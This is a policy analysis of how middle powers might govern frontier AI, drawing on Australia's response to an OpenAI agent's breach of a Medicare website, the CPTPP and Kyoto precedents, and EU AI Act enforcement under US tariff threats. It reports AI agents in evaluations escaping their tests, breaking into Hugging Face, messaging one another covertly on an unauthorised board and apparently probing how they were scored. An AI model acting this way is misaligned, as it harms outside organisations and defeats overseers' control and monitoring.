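Albanese complained to Altman directly and set up a review. He said it would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). No charges had followed by November. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.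 The same report says the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question. When journalists asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because no law had been broken, he did not answer directly. It is therefore unclear whether Australian law was too weak or the authorities chose not to use it.

Intent is a likely obstacle to prosecution, because hacking offences generally require a person who meant to gain access, and OpenAI says its models took actions the company did not intend. The review suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent" harm, which would not require prosecutors to show that anyone at the company wanted the break-in. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains that the offence would apply when a company's model does something harmful and the company has not taken reasonable steps to stop it.

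On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a regulator that could penalise companies for breaking mandatory safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations call for officials to consider a reporting requirement but do not create one or set a start date. The government intends to put a bill to parliament in 2027.

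Outsiders are most likely to succeed with reporting requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that disclosure was currently at their own discretion and that they would welcome a duty to report, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. A report costs little and delays no product, so even a mid-sized market may be enough to secure it. A strict deadline could have removed most of the 30 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the 54 days before that, when the company did not know what its agent had done.

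The incident that prompted OpenAI's review also began inside the company. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It seems they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

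Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In both cases, the agents caused the damage during internal evaluations, so rules that apply only when a company puts a model on sale would not have covered them.

### Supply-chain pressure

Chips are the one control point that also affects internal models, because a company needs them whether or not it plans to sell what it trains. In principle, the countries that make chips and chip-making machines could demand incident reports or access for inspectors in return for continued supply.

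Several analysts want middle powers to acquire this kind of leverage. Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* recommends that they find a bottleneck between AI progress and its real-world effects, then build their economic and foreign policy around it. Winter-Levy and his co-authors call supply-chain leverage valuable in almost every future they consider, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. But these writers mainly want to protect access to frontier models and a share of the economic gains. A government that uses its leverage to keep its access has less left to use for safety rules.

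Other countries also depend on the United States. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in California, which gives Washington some influence over where the machines are sold. Leicht himself says that middle powers rely on foreign systems to defend against AI-powered threats. A country that provoked a cut-off could lose its best tools for finding flaws in its own networks just as other people's agents were probing them. Gupta (2026) argues in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that countries can choose only how dependent to be, since even one that builds its own military AI still needs foreign chips, models and cloud services. Gideon Rachman similarly writes in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent.

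An embargo would also hurt some countries more than others. Most of the chip suppliers it would depend on are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. These companies would lose some of their best customers, and all four countries rely on the United States for their security. A coalition of fifty states might vote for an embargo, but these four governments would have to carry it out and face the reprisals.

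Going along with Washington also has drawbacks. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for national AI strategies, but accepts that siding with a superpower can be the most rational option for a state with acute security threats or limited technical capacity. However, the junior partner may have to adopt the superpower's standards and regulations even when they conflict with what its own people want.

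Forethought, a research organisation, suggests friendlier ways to deter a cut-off. Middle powers could host secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access, use so much AI that losing them would seriously hurt the companies, and buy shares in the developers. Hosting data centres is the most promising of these for safety, because the host can make inspections a condition of the deal. But it would not guarantee access, since the US government could still give orders to the American company using the data centre. Heavy use would not guarantee access either. Anthropic had plenty of reasons to keep its foreign customers in June 2026, but it still had to obey the US government. Heavier use would also make the customer country more dependent.

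Threatening to withhold chip exports could plausibly deter Washington from cutting off its allies, but it is a poor way to regulate an AI laboratory. No company would expect an embargo for filing an incident report late, because the penalty would be far too severe. Smaller demands are more believable, especially if a supplier writes them into contracts or licences from the start instead of threatening to stop deliveries later.

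### Carnegie's four scenarios

Outsiders' leverage will also depend on the technology. Winter-Levy and his co-authors build four scenarios for middle powers by varying the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", their term for how far the best systems are ahead of cheaper ones such as open-source models.

In "Chokepoint World", the scenario with fast progress and a large gap, one company or a small group develops systems that others cannot easily copy. Developers learn to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the United States keeps its lead in chips by enforcing export controls. Washington then has the means and the motive to ration access. Allied governments may lobby for privileged access for their own agencies, but the public gets little. According to Carnegie, the beginnings of this were visible in June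 2026, when the government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public before relenting.

The other three scenarios, "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage", cover the remaining combinations of speed and gap. The authors say the world may shift from one scenario to another. They advise governments to keep their options open and hedge against the most dangerous futures, but warn that a country that waits for complete certainty may act too late.

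The capability gap between the best model and its alternatives matters for safety rules as well as for access. When the gap is large, a coalition would struggle to make a credible threat to ban the best model, because the ban would hurt its own economy and the developer knows it. Hindustan Times proposes that middle powers jointly threaten to switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if Washington restricts access. That threat is credible only when the gap is small. But a small gap also means that many other developers, including some outside the United States, have models nearly as capable, so binding a few American companies would remove less of the danger.

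A coalition also needs members that want joint rules. The European Council on Foreign Relations says most middle powers are currently uninterested in joint regulation, citing Japan's innovation-focused AI law and India's light-touch approach. It advises them to start with shared research and computing power and leave governance for later.

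## What does the Trans-Pacific trade pact show about going on without the United States?

Twelve countries, including the United States, signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) in Auckland in February 2016. The treaty cut tariffs and set common rules on subjects from data transfers to state-owned companies. Its signatories produced 36% of world GDP in 2014, according to Petri and Plummer (2016), in *The Economic Effects of the Trans-Pacific Partnership*. Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, in one of his first acts as president, but within two years the other countries had a version in force. Whether governments could also cooperate on AI without the United States depends on why this worked for trade.

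### The 85% rule

The eleven remaining signatories could not proceed with the TPP as it stood because of a clause in its last chapter, which Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text* reproduces. The treaty would take effect 60 days after all twelve signatories had ratified it. If that did not happen within two years, ratification by six or more would be enough, provided they had produced at least 85% of the group's combined GDP in 2013.

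The United States accounted for 60% of that GDP and Japan for 17%, according to *Going It Alone in the Asia-Pacific* (Petri, Plummer and colleagues, 2017). Either country could therefore block the treaty by not ratifying it. The other eleven members made up about 40% of the GDP without the United States and 83% without Japan, and neither share was enough for the treaty to take effect.

Japan itself had proposed the rule, as Inside Trade's *TPP Countries Move Toward Japanese Proposal On Entry Into Force* (2015) reported. The rule made some sense at the time, since neither Japan nor the United States would have wanted to open its markets without the other, but nobody seems to have planned for one of them leaving.

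### How the eleven rescued it

Several governments doubted that the treaty was worth saving. Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, called a TPP without the United States "meaningless". Vietnam hesitated because it had expected most of its gains to come from American customers. Canada and Mexico were busy renegotiating their trade agreement with Washington. The Japan Times (2017) reported in March that the remaining members could go ahead, wait for Trump or Congress to change course, or prioritise a separate Asian agreement that China favoured. Six former trade envoys urged them to go ahead.

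Australia and New Zealand showed interest at a meeting in Chile that month. Japan changed its mind in April, when it appointed a chief negotiator for a TPP without the United States. Petri and colleagues explain that the Japanese parliament had already approved the original treaty, and that going ahead would sustain domestic reforms, give Japan a say in international rules and perhaps bring the Americans back. Japan's decision mattered most because it was by far the largest remaining economy, with more than 40% of the eleven countries' combined GDP. Negotiators met in Toronto, Hanoi, Hakone and Sydney over the next few months.

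The remaining members made few changes to the original Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP). The new treaty, published by Global Affairs Canada as *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (CPTPP), has only seven articles in its main text. The first incorporates nearly all of the TPP by reference. The second suspends the provisions listed in an annex until the members agree to restore them. The Hinrich Foundation (2018) counted 22 suspended elements in a text of roughly 600 pages, and found that no country had changed its specific promises on goods, services or investment.

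Half of the 22 suspended provisions are in the intellectual property chapter, and IP-Watch's *TPP Texts Show Suspended IP Provisions* (November 2017) lists them. The eleven remaining countries suspended longer copyright terms, patent extensions to make up for official delays, and rules on digital locks and the liability of internet providers. They also suspended protection for the test data behind biologics, which are medicines made from living cells. American negotiators had wanted twelve years of protection for that data and settled for about eight. Outside intellectual property, the eleven countries suspended foreign investors' right to bring arbitration claims over certain contracts with governments, and some rules on express delivery.

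Most of the suspended provisions had been American demands, which is unsurprising because many of the companies that own valuable patents, films and software are American. The other countries had accepted them partly in exchange for selling more to the United States, and had little reason to keep them once that market was no longer on offer. Suspending the provisions instead of deleting them left a familiar deal for the United States to come back to. *Beyond TPP*, from the United States Studies Centre in Australia, described a clear pathway for an American return as one of the main attractions of going ahead. AI bodies could also suspend provisions instead of deleting them.

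The eleven also replaced the 85% rule with one that did not depend on GDP, so no single country could block the agreement. The CPTPP would take effect 60 days after six signatories, or half of them if that was fewer, had ratified it. The eleven signed it in Santiago on 8 March 2018, and on 30 December it entered into force for the first six to ratify it.

### Growth, and a setback

Britain was the first new member. The members again avoided giving anyone a veto. According to a UK Government summary, British accession could take effect once everyone had ratified it, or after fifteen months if Britain and six members had. It took effect by the second route on 15 December 2024. The bloc now has twelve members with more than 15% of world GDP, according to the New Zealand Government's *New Zealand welcomes Costa Rica joining CPTPP* (2026). That is less than half the original TPP's share.

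The same announcement, from May 2026, welcomed Costa Rica as the thirteenth member, but President Laura Fernández shelved the accession on 28 October and dismissed her trade minister. A letter to the members on 13 November, printed in La Nación's *Esta es la carta con la que Costa Rica comunicó decisión* (2026), confirmed that the country would not sign but gave no reason. The Taiwanese news site UDN, in *CPTPP與歐盟推供應鏈預警 防範貿易武器化* (2026), attributed the decision to opposition from farmers and complaints that the talks had lacked transparency.

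Other countries still want to join. At a meeting in Hanoi on 26 and 27 November, the members agreed to open accession talks with Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, according to VietnamPlus' *CPTPP charts new course for development following 11th Commission Meeting* (2026). They also agreed to set up a support office, temporarily based in Japan. The pact had managed without one for almost eight years, so an agreement of this kind needs very little central administration if its members mostly carry out their promises at home.

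### What the eleven gained

Petri and his colleagues used the same kind of model to estimate the effects of both versions. It represents households, companies and governments across the world economy. They projected incomes in 2030 without a new agreement. Then they lowered the trade barriers that the agreement covered in the model, found the new prices at which supply equalled demand, and compared the two results. The table shows the estimated change in annual income, in billions of 2015 dollars.

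| | With the United States | Without it | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 125 | 46 | 37% |
| Malaysia | 52 | 21 | 40% |
| Vietnam | 41 | 11 | 27% |
| Canada | 37 | 22 | 59% |
| Mexico | 22 | 16 | 73% |
| Australia | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| All eleven remaining members | 334 | 157 | 47% |
| United States | 131 | −2 | None |
| World | 492 | 147 | 30% |

Without the United States, the world's total gains from the pact fall by 70%, but much of that is the loss of America's own gains. The eleven remaining members keep nearly half of theirs. Countries that had hoped for better access to American customers lose the most. Australia, Canada and Mexico lose less because they already had trade agreements with the United States.

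No member does better without the United States than with it. But by 2017 the original treaty was no longer available, so the useful comparison was with having no agreement. All eleven members, including Vietnam, do better than they would with no agreement.

These are forecasts, and Petri and Plummer warn that their original estimates could be a third too high or too low. The 2017 study also came out before the eleven countries had agreed which provisions to suspend, so it assumes that they would keep the TPP's full standards. This probably matters little for the totals, because the tariff cuts survived. There is more reason to doubt this type of model itself. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)* (2016) describes a Tufts University study which projected that the original TPP would eliminate 770,000 jobs in its member countries. Petri and Plummer could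 not have found such a loss, because they assume that trade agreements leave total employment unchanged. Their estimates are better evidence of how the gains compare across countries and versions of the pact than of how large those gains are.

The smaller pact benefited its members because the gains came from one another's markets, and members could keep those gains from outsiders. When Japan cuts its tariff on Australian beef, Australian farmers sell more and Japanese shoppers pay less, whatever the United States does. Petri and colleagues expected Australia, Canada and Mexico to pick up some sales in countries such as Japan that might otherwise have gone to American exporters, which would offset part of their losses from the US withdrawal. This advantage may not last, though. Under a separate deal with Washington, Japan cut its tariff on American beef in January 2020 to the level that CPTPP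 members pay.

Staying out still left the United States worse off, and the study suggested that it might eventually recognize this and change its mind. It has not done so in almost ten years, and deals like the one on beef give it less reason to. New members could in principle make up for its absence. The study calculated that adding Indonesia, South Korea, the Philippines, Taiwan and Thailand would raise members' combined gains to $486 billion, slightly more than under the original TPP, but none of the five has joined yet.

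### Kyoto, where the missing state mattered more

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty adopted in December 1997, also went ahead without the United States. Industrialised countries promised to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, according to the treaty text on the Latvian legal portal Likumi.lv.

The Kyoto Protocol's entry-into-force rule resembled the TPP's. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, at least 55 parties had to ratify, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36%. After President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, the protocol could still take effect because the other industrialised countries accounted for 64%,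 but that was only nine percentage points above the threshold.

Russia had 17% of the emissions. If it had also stayed out, the remaining countries would have had about 47% and the protocol would have failed. The American withdrawal therefore made Russia's ratification vital, as UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* describes. Russia delivered its ratification in November 2004, and the protocol became binding on 128 parties on 16 February 2005, as Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 2005* (2004) records.

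Kyoto's supporters got their treaty, but it did not limit emissions from the United States, which had the largest share, or from China and other developing countries. A member that cut its emissions paid the full cost, while every country benefited, including the United States. A country outside the treaty could even gain if factories moved there to avoid the rules. Under the CPTPP, by contrast, outsiders lose sales.

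The two thresholds also served different purposes. The eleven could drop the GDP rule without damaging the TPP, because tariff cuts work even among six countries. Without the 55% rule, the Kyoto Protocol could have taken effect with countries that produced hardly any of the emissions, and it would then have done little for the climate.

### Which of the two does AI resemble?

How well the trade pact works as a precedent depends on what governments want to do together. Shared test methods are fairly close to the pact. If the Japanese and British institutes develop a way to measure whether a model can help someone break into a network, each saves work and can check the other's results. They don't need the United States for that, and they can test any model they can access, including those that anyone can download.

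Shared AI testing differs from tariffs in two ways. The institutes can share good testing methods, but they need a developer's permission to inspect its models. American companies can also use published tests for free, so the United States would lose little by staying out. A forecast loss of sales did not bring it back to the trade pact, so there is no reason to expect shared testing to bring it into joint work on AI.

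Incident reports are similar, because each government receives more warnings as more governments take part. A warning from Australia about an AI agent breaking into government websites would help Japan and Canada check their own. UDN reports that the CPTPP and the EU have just agreed to start such a network for trade, in which officials will warn one another early about broken supply chains. The weakness for AI is that governments may depend on companies to report incidents. Australia had nothing to pass on about the Medicare intrusion until OpenAI reported it.

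Limits on frontier development look much more like Kyoto. Suppose thirty countries agreed to ban training models above a certain level of capability on their territory. Most of them have no company that could train such a model, so the agreement would require almost no change from them. The main American and Chinese developers would be free to continue, and any developer the agreement did cover could move to a country outside it.

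In one respect, AI is harder to govern by partial agreement than climate is. Warming depends on the total amount of greenhouse gas, so a treaty that covers half of emissions can still prevent some of the damage. With the most serious AI risks, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen, a single model outside the agreement could be enough to cause the harm. Limits that leave out the leading developers may therefore improve safety by much less than the share of models they cover.

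The TPP's history is also relevant to how governments should write the rule for when an AI agreement takes effect. A threshold based on computing power, such as 85% of the world's total, would give Washington the same veto it had over the TPP. Requiring a set number of countries to ratify would avoid that. This is the better choice for shared testing, because a small group can start and benefit at once. But if an agreement to limit AI development used the same rule, it would take effect while restraining almost nobody.

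Conditions of sale fall somewhere in between. They rely on access to the members' own markets, as the trade pact does. The CPTPP and the EU together account for about a third of world GDP, by UDN's figures. If both required the same tests before a frontier model could be sold, few developers would want to lose all those customers. But none of the four results that Canada's trade minister listed after the two blocs' November meeting concerned AI.

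The trade comparison also makes AI governance without the United States look easier than it is. The eleven remaining countries inherited a finished treaty, which they had spent years negotiating with American help, and changed only a small part of it. The United States left nothing comparable for frontier AI. The safety institutes share some methods and working habits, but countries that want mandatory reporting or inspections would have to write the rules from scratch, and they would need a country to lead the negotiations, as Japan did in 2017.

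### A less tolerant United States

The eleven also had the advantage that Washington did not try to stop them. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t fall for the middle-power mirage* (2026) argues that the United States used to be a "permissive hegemon", a dominant power that let its allies pursue projects it disliked. The United States refused to join the International Criminal Court but did little to keep others out, and it barely contested the CPTPP. In Trump's second term, the article says, Washington has turned to coercion. It has imposed sanctions on officials of the court, and it threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada went ahead with a trade deal with China. If this is right, the CPTPP is a poor guide to what allies can do now, because it was created when the United States was more permissive.

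The change is real, but the contrast with the past is slightly overstated. In 2002 Congress authorised the president to use force to free Americans held by the International Criminal Court, and in 2020 the first Trump administration, which left the CPTPP alone, imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor. The two cases differed because the court claimed the power to prosecute Americans, while the trade pact only gave its members better terms with one another. The threat to Canada was slightly different, since Washington objected to Canada's partner, China.

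Recent events around the CPTPP are hard to interpret. Hours before the Hanoi meeting in November 2026, the Trump administration announced new tariffs on 14 countries, according to *Pacific trade bloc, ASEAN meet in Vietnam* (2026). The targets included CPTPP members Japan, Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam, but also Thailand and the EU, which are not members. The stated reason was excess industrial capacity, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Washington was punishing countries for belonging to the bloc.

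The members went ahead with the meeting. VietnamPlus' *Le CPTPP trace une nouvelle voie pour son développement* (2026) reports that they also created a platform for cooperation against economic coercion. Reports of the meeting don't describe how the platform will work or whether members will have to help one another, but governments are unlikely to have set it up unless they thought the threat was real.

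In AI, the objection that the United States might retaliate is weakest for shared test methods, the kind of cooperation that already looks most promising. They put no duty on American companies, and the United States still takes part in the network of safety institutes, so it would be strange for it to punish other countries for work its own officials help to organise. Requiring American developers to report incidents is riskier, because it claims some authority over Americans, and Washington has already made trade threats over European digital rules. Mandatory testing or limits on development would be riskier still. The measures most likely to provoke retaliation are therefore also the ones for which other countries most need American participation.

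The Atlantic Council also argues that middle powers will struggle to build lasting coalitions without Washington to bring them together. The CPTPP is a good counterexample for trade, since Japan took over that role and the pact has lasted. But its members were dividing gains, while a coalition that defied Washington over frontier AI would have to divide losses. These would fall unevenly, as a US tariff on cars, for example, would hurt Japan far more than New Zealand. Before confronting Washington, the members would need to agree on how to compensate whichever of them Washington hits hardest, which the eleven CPTPP countries never had to do to save the TPP.

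## Can the European Union hold American AI companies to its rules under trade pressure?

The European Union has binding rules for frontier AI, while most other governments are still discussing whether to adopt their own. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to investigate and fine the developers of the most capable models, most of which are American. The Trump administration has threatened tariffs in response to EU fines on American technology companies, so enforcing the Act could lead to tariffs on European exporters who have nothing to do with AI.

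### How the Act reaches a company in California

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time for distribution or use in the course of business, even free of charge. A Californian developer that sells access to French customers over the internet must therefore obey the Act, even if all its staff and computers are in the United States. It must also appoint a representative in the EU to keep its documents and deal with officials.

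All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If a model may pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, its provider must also test it, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, none of which the Paris statement mentioned.

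The Act states these duties in general terms. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns them into specific steps that companies can follow to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

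Meta still has to obey the Act, and Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information. But the code gives signatories five days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model to send a first report, whereas the Act requires only that they report without undue delay. Australia had no such deadline when OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion.

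### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Christoph describes its powers as a series of increasingly severe steps.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand technical documents and reports | Two rounds of requests |
| Evaluation | Test the model itself, with access to source code if needed | None announced |
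| Measures | Order changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None announced |
| Fines | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

The Commission can evaluate a model if the company's documents are not enough, or if the EU's panel of 60 independent scientists warns of a systemic risk. Before ordering any measures, it can negotiate with the company, make the company's promises legally binding and close the case. It can fine a company for breaching its duties, refusing to hand over information or refusing to give access to the model.

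The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said all the companies had replied and officials were analysing the answers, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* in Diário de Notícias.

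On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already described the Commission as investigating the two companies in October. Virkkunen was more cautious, telling reporters in Lisbon that information requests always come first and that opening investigations was also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although the companies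 have to report them. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A duty to report does little when a company is unaware of an incident, as in the Medicare case.

The lack of a fine on a model developer after four months is not evidence of weakness, because the Commission took more than two years to issue its first fine under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. It began enforcing that law against the largest platforms in August 2023 and opened a case against X within months, but did not fine the company until December 2025, when it imposed €120 million. At that pace, the first fine on a model developer would come in late 2028, when the model in question would be long out of date.

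The AI Office also has few people to enforce the rules. Of its 145 staff, 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official quoted by Soares. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that wants early enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This makes sense, since the worst risks come from those models and the office could not examine every provider closely.

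### Does an escaped test model count?

The incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, say this places the tests outside the Commission's authority.

A Commission official replied that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

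The lawyers have the simpler argument, because an agent that breaks into a server is not a product supplied to customers. The Commission's best reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that reaches other people's computers arguably counts as one. The Commission would also have an easier case if the model involved was already on sale in Europe, since providers must manage such a model's risks for as long as it stays on the market.

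The EU has less power over a company that keeps its strongest model for its own use. According to a recital, an explanatory passage that introduces an EU law, a model used only for internal processes does not count as placed on the market, provided those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect the rights of people in the EU. The second condition might bring an agent that attacked a European hospital under the rules, but officials could invoke it only after the attack.

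### Would the rules spread beyond Europe?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules can become global rules without a treaty. Companies adopt an EU standard everywhere because that is cheaper than making different products for different markets. Bradford's 2020 book *The Brussels Effect* lists five conditions for this: a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, a preference for strict rules, targets of regulation that cannot move away, and products that companies cannot easily vary by market.

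The EU has about 450 million mostly wealthy consumers, so its market is large enough to interest any developer. Whether compliance is worth the cost depends on each company's profits there, which the developers do not publish. Most of them signed the code and all answered the August questions, which suggests that so far they would rather comply than leave.

The EU's ability to enforce its rules is more doubtful. Christoph points out that the Commission imposes these fines itself, which avoids the delays of enforcing privacy law through 27 national systems. But it has to judge models that change every few months. In an open letter described by Uuk, signatories including the research groups The Future Society and Pour Demain complain that the most demanding duties still depend on what the companies say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and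 test results.

The EU prefers strict rules. It has kept the AI Act's requirements for frontier models while delaying other parts of the Act, and few other governments have rules as demanding.

Bradford's fourth condition explains why the EU regulates consumer goods more successfully than finance, because a bank can move its money to another country while a company cannot move European consumers. The Act has the same advantage over developers that sell to Europeans, who cannot escape it by moving their computers. They can still withhold or delay a product. In 2024 Meta excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for its Llama 3.2 models that could process images. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU at the end of February 2025.

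These cases are weak evidence against the AI Act in particular, because both releases came before its duties for general-purpose models applied, and Meta's complaints at the time were largely about privacy law. They do show that a company may accept a smaller European market for a while, in which case Europeans get a product late or not at all.

The last condition, indivisibility, holds for only some parts of the Act. A developer usually sells the same underlying model everywhere, so once it has tested that model for cyber or biological dangers, the results apply outside the EU too, and anyone in the world can read its public summary of training data. But the developer can easily release the model in the United States first, or block a feature for European accounts. The EU can therefore spread testing and documentation beyond its borders more easily than it can delay a release there.

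Bradford's theory also largely leaves out governments that retaliate on a company's behalf. In her account, a company compares its European revenue with its own costs. American tariffs would fall on other companies, such as German carmakers, so the Commission could have the stronger position against an AI developer and still back down.

### Washington's threats

American pressure on the EU has mostly concerned the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology companies treat competitors. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum telling officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules that burden American technology companies. The White House named both laws in its summary of the memorandum, but not the AI Act.

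In July 2025 the EU and the United States agreed a trade truce in Turnberry, Scotland. Their joint statement of 21 August capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. Both promised to address unjustified digital trade barriers but did not define them. The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make heavy users of telecoms networks pay the carriers. The statement does not mention the AI Act, and the Commission said that its right to regulate had not been part of the deal.

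Four days later Trump threatened countries with tariffs and limits on chip exports if they had digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. After the EU fined Google about $3.5 billion in September 2025, he threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, The Hill reported. Section 301 allows the president to impose tariffs in response to foreign practices that his trade officials find unfair.

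The threats became more personal that December, after the fine on X. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the United States, including Mistral AI, Europe's best-known model developer. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton and four other Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of censoring Americans. As a commissioner, Breton had overseen the Digital Services Act and the drafting of the AI Act. The United States gives up almost nothing by imposing a visa ban, and an official who expects to work with American companies later may take the threat seriously.

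The European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act on 23 July 2026, ten days before the Commission's AI powers began. The case concerned how Google ranks search results and restricts app developers from steering customers elsewhere (Campbell, *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*, 2026). Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, called the fine part of an "increasingly aggressive approach targeting U.S. technology firms" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). The next day Trump promised to "immediately initiate" a Section 301 investigation and said the EU would pay "a very big price" (Reuters, *Trump says US to launch EU probe over 'illegal' Google fine*).

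The American complaint about EU fines is reasonable in one respect. Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, quotes France's Europe minister describing a Google fine of roughly $5 billion as "a new revenue stream". A government that talks this way gives people reason to suspect it wants the money more than compliance. But the German broadcaster DW points out that Trump's claim that the EU fines companies "for no reason at all" is false. One of the Google cases had been under review for almost eight years.

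The digital investigation had apparently not begun more than four months after Trump's promise. USTR told Politico in the summer that it would open one soon, according to iPress' *Трамп знову посилює торговельні погрози. Цього разу Європа не ведеться*. On 28 November, however, Townhall was still urging Trump to open it.

### Tariff powers after the Supreme Court ruling

Trump has less freedom to raise tariffs than he had in 2025. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency powers law, which had let him act almost overnight. He can still use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, but the US Trade Representative must first investigate and hear comments. He can also use Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 to put tariffs on particular goods, such as cars and steel, on national security grounds.

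The administration has been rebuilding its tariffs on this basis. After an investigation into forced labour, it imposed duties of 10% or 12.5% on dozens of trading partners, and the EU has faced the 10% rate since July. On 25 November USTR proposed a rate of up to 15% for the EU over excess industrial capacity. The rate could instead be 20% if Washington finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). The proposed rates would include the forced-labour duties rather than add to them, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries* (2026). Hearings begin on 25 January 2027.

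*EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück* (Frankl, 2026) reports that the Commission rejected the finding and said it expected Washington to keep to the 15% ceiling. None of this is officially about technology rules, but Washington could use the 20% alternative in a dispute about AI. If the Commission withdrew an American model from sale, Washington would already have an investigation and a higher rate prepared, and it could say that the EU had failed to honour its commitments on digital barriers.

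### Comparing a fine with the trade at stake

The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If all these goods faced a 20% tariff instead of 15%, the extra duty would be about €26.5 billion a year. This is an upper limit, because many goods are exempt or fall under separate tariffs, and exporters would sell less at the higher rate.

| Amount at stake | Size |
|---|---|
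| Maximum AI Act fine on a developer with €30 billion in turnover (invented) | €0.9 billion |
| Google's fine of July 2026 | €0.89 billion |
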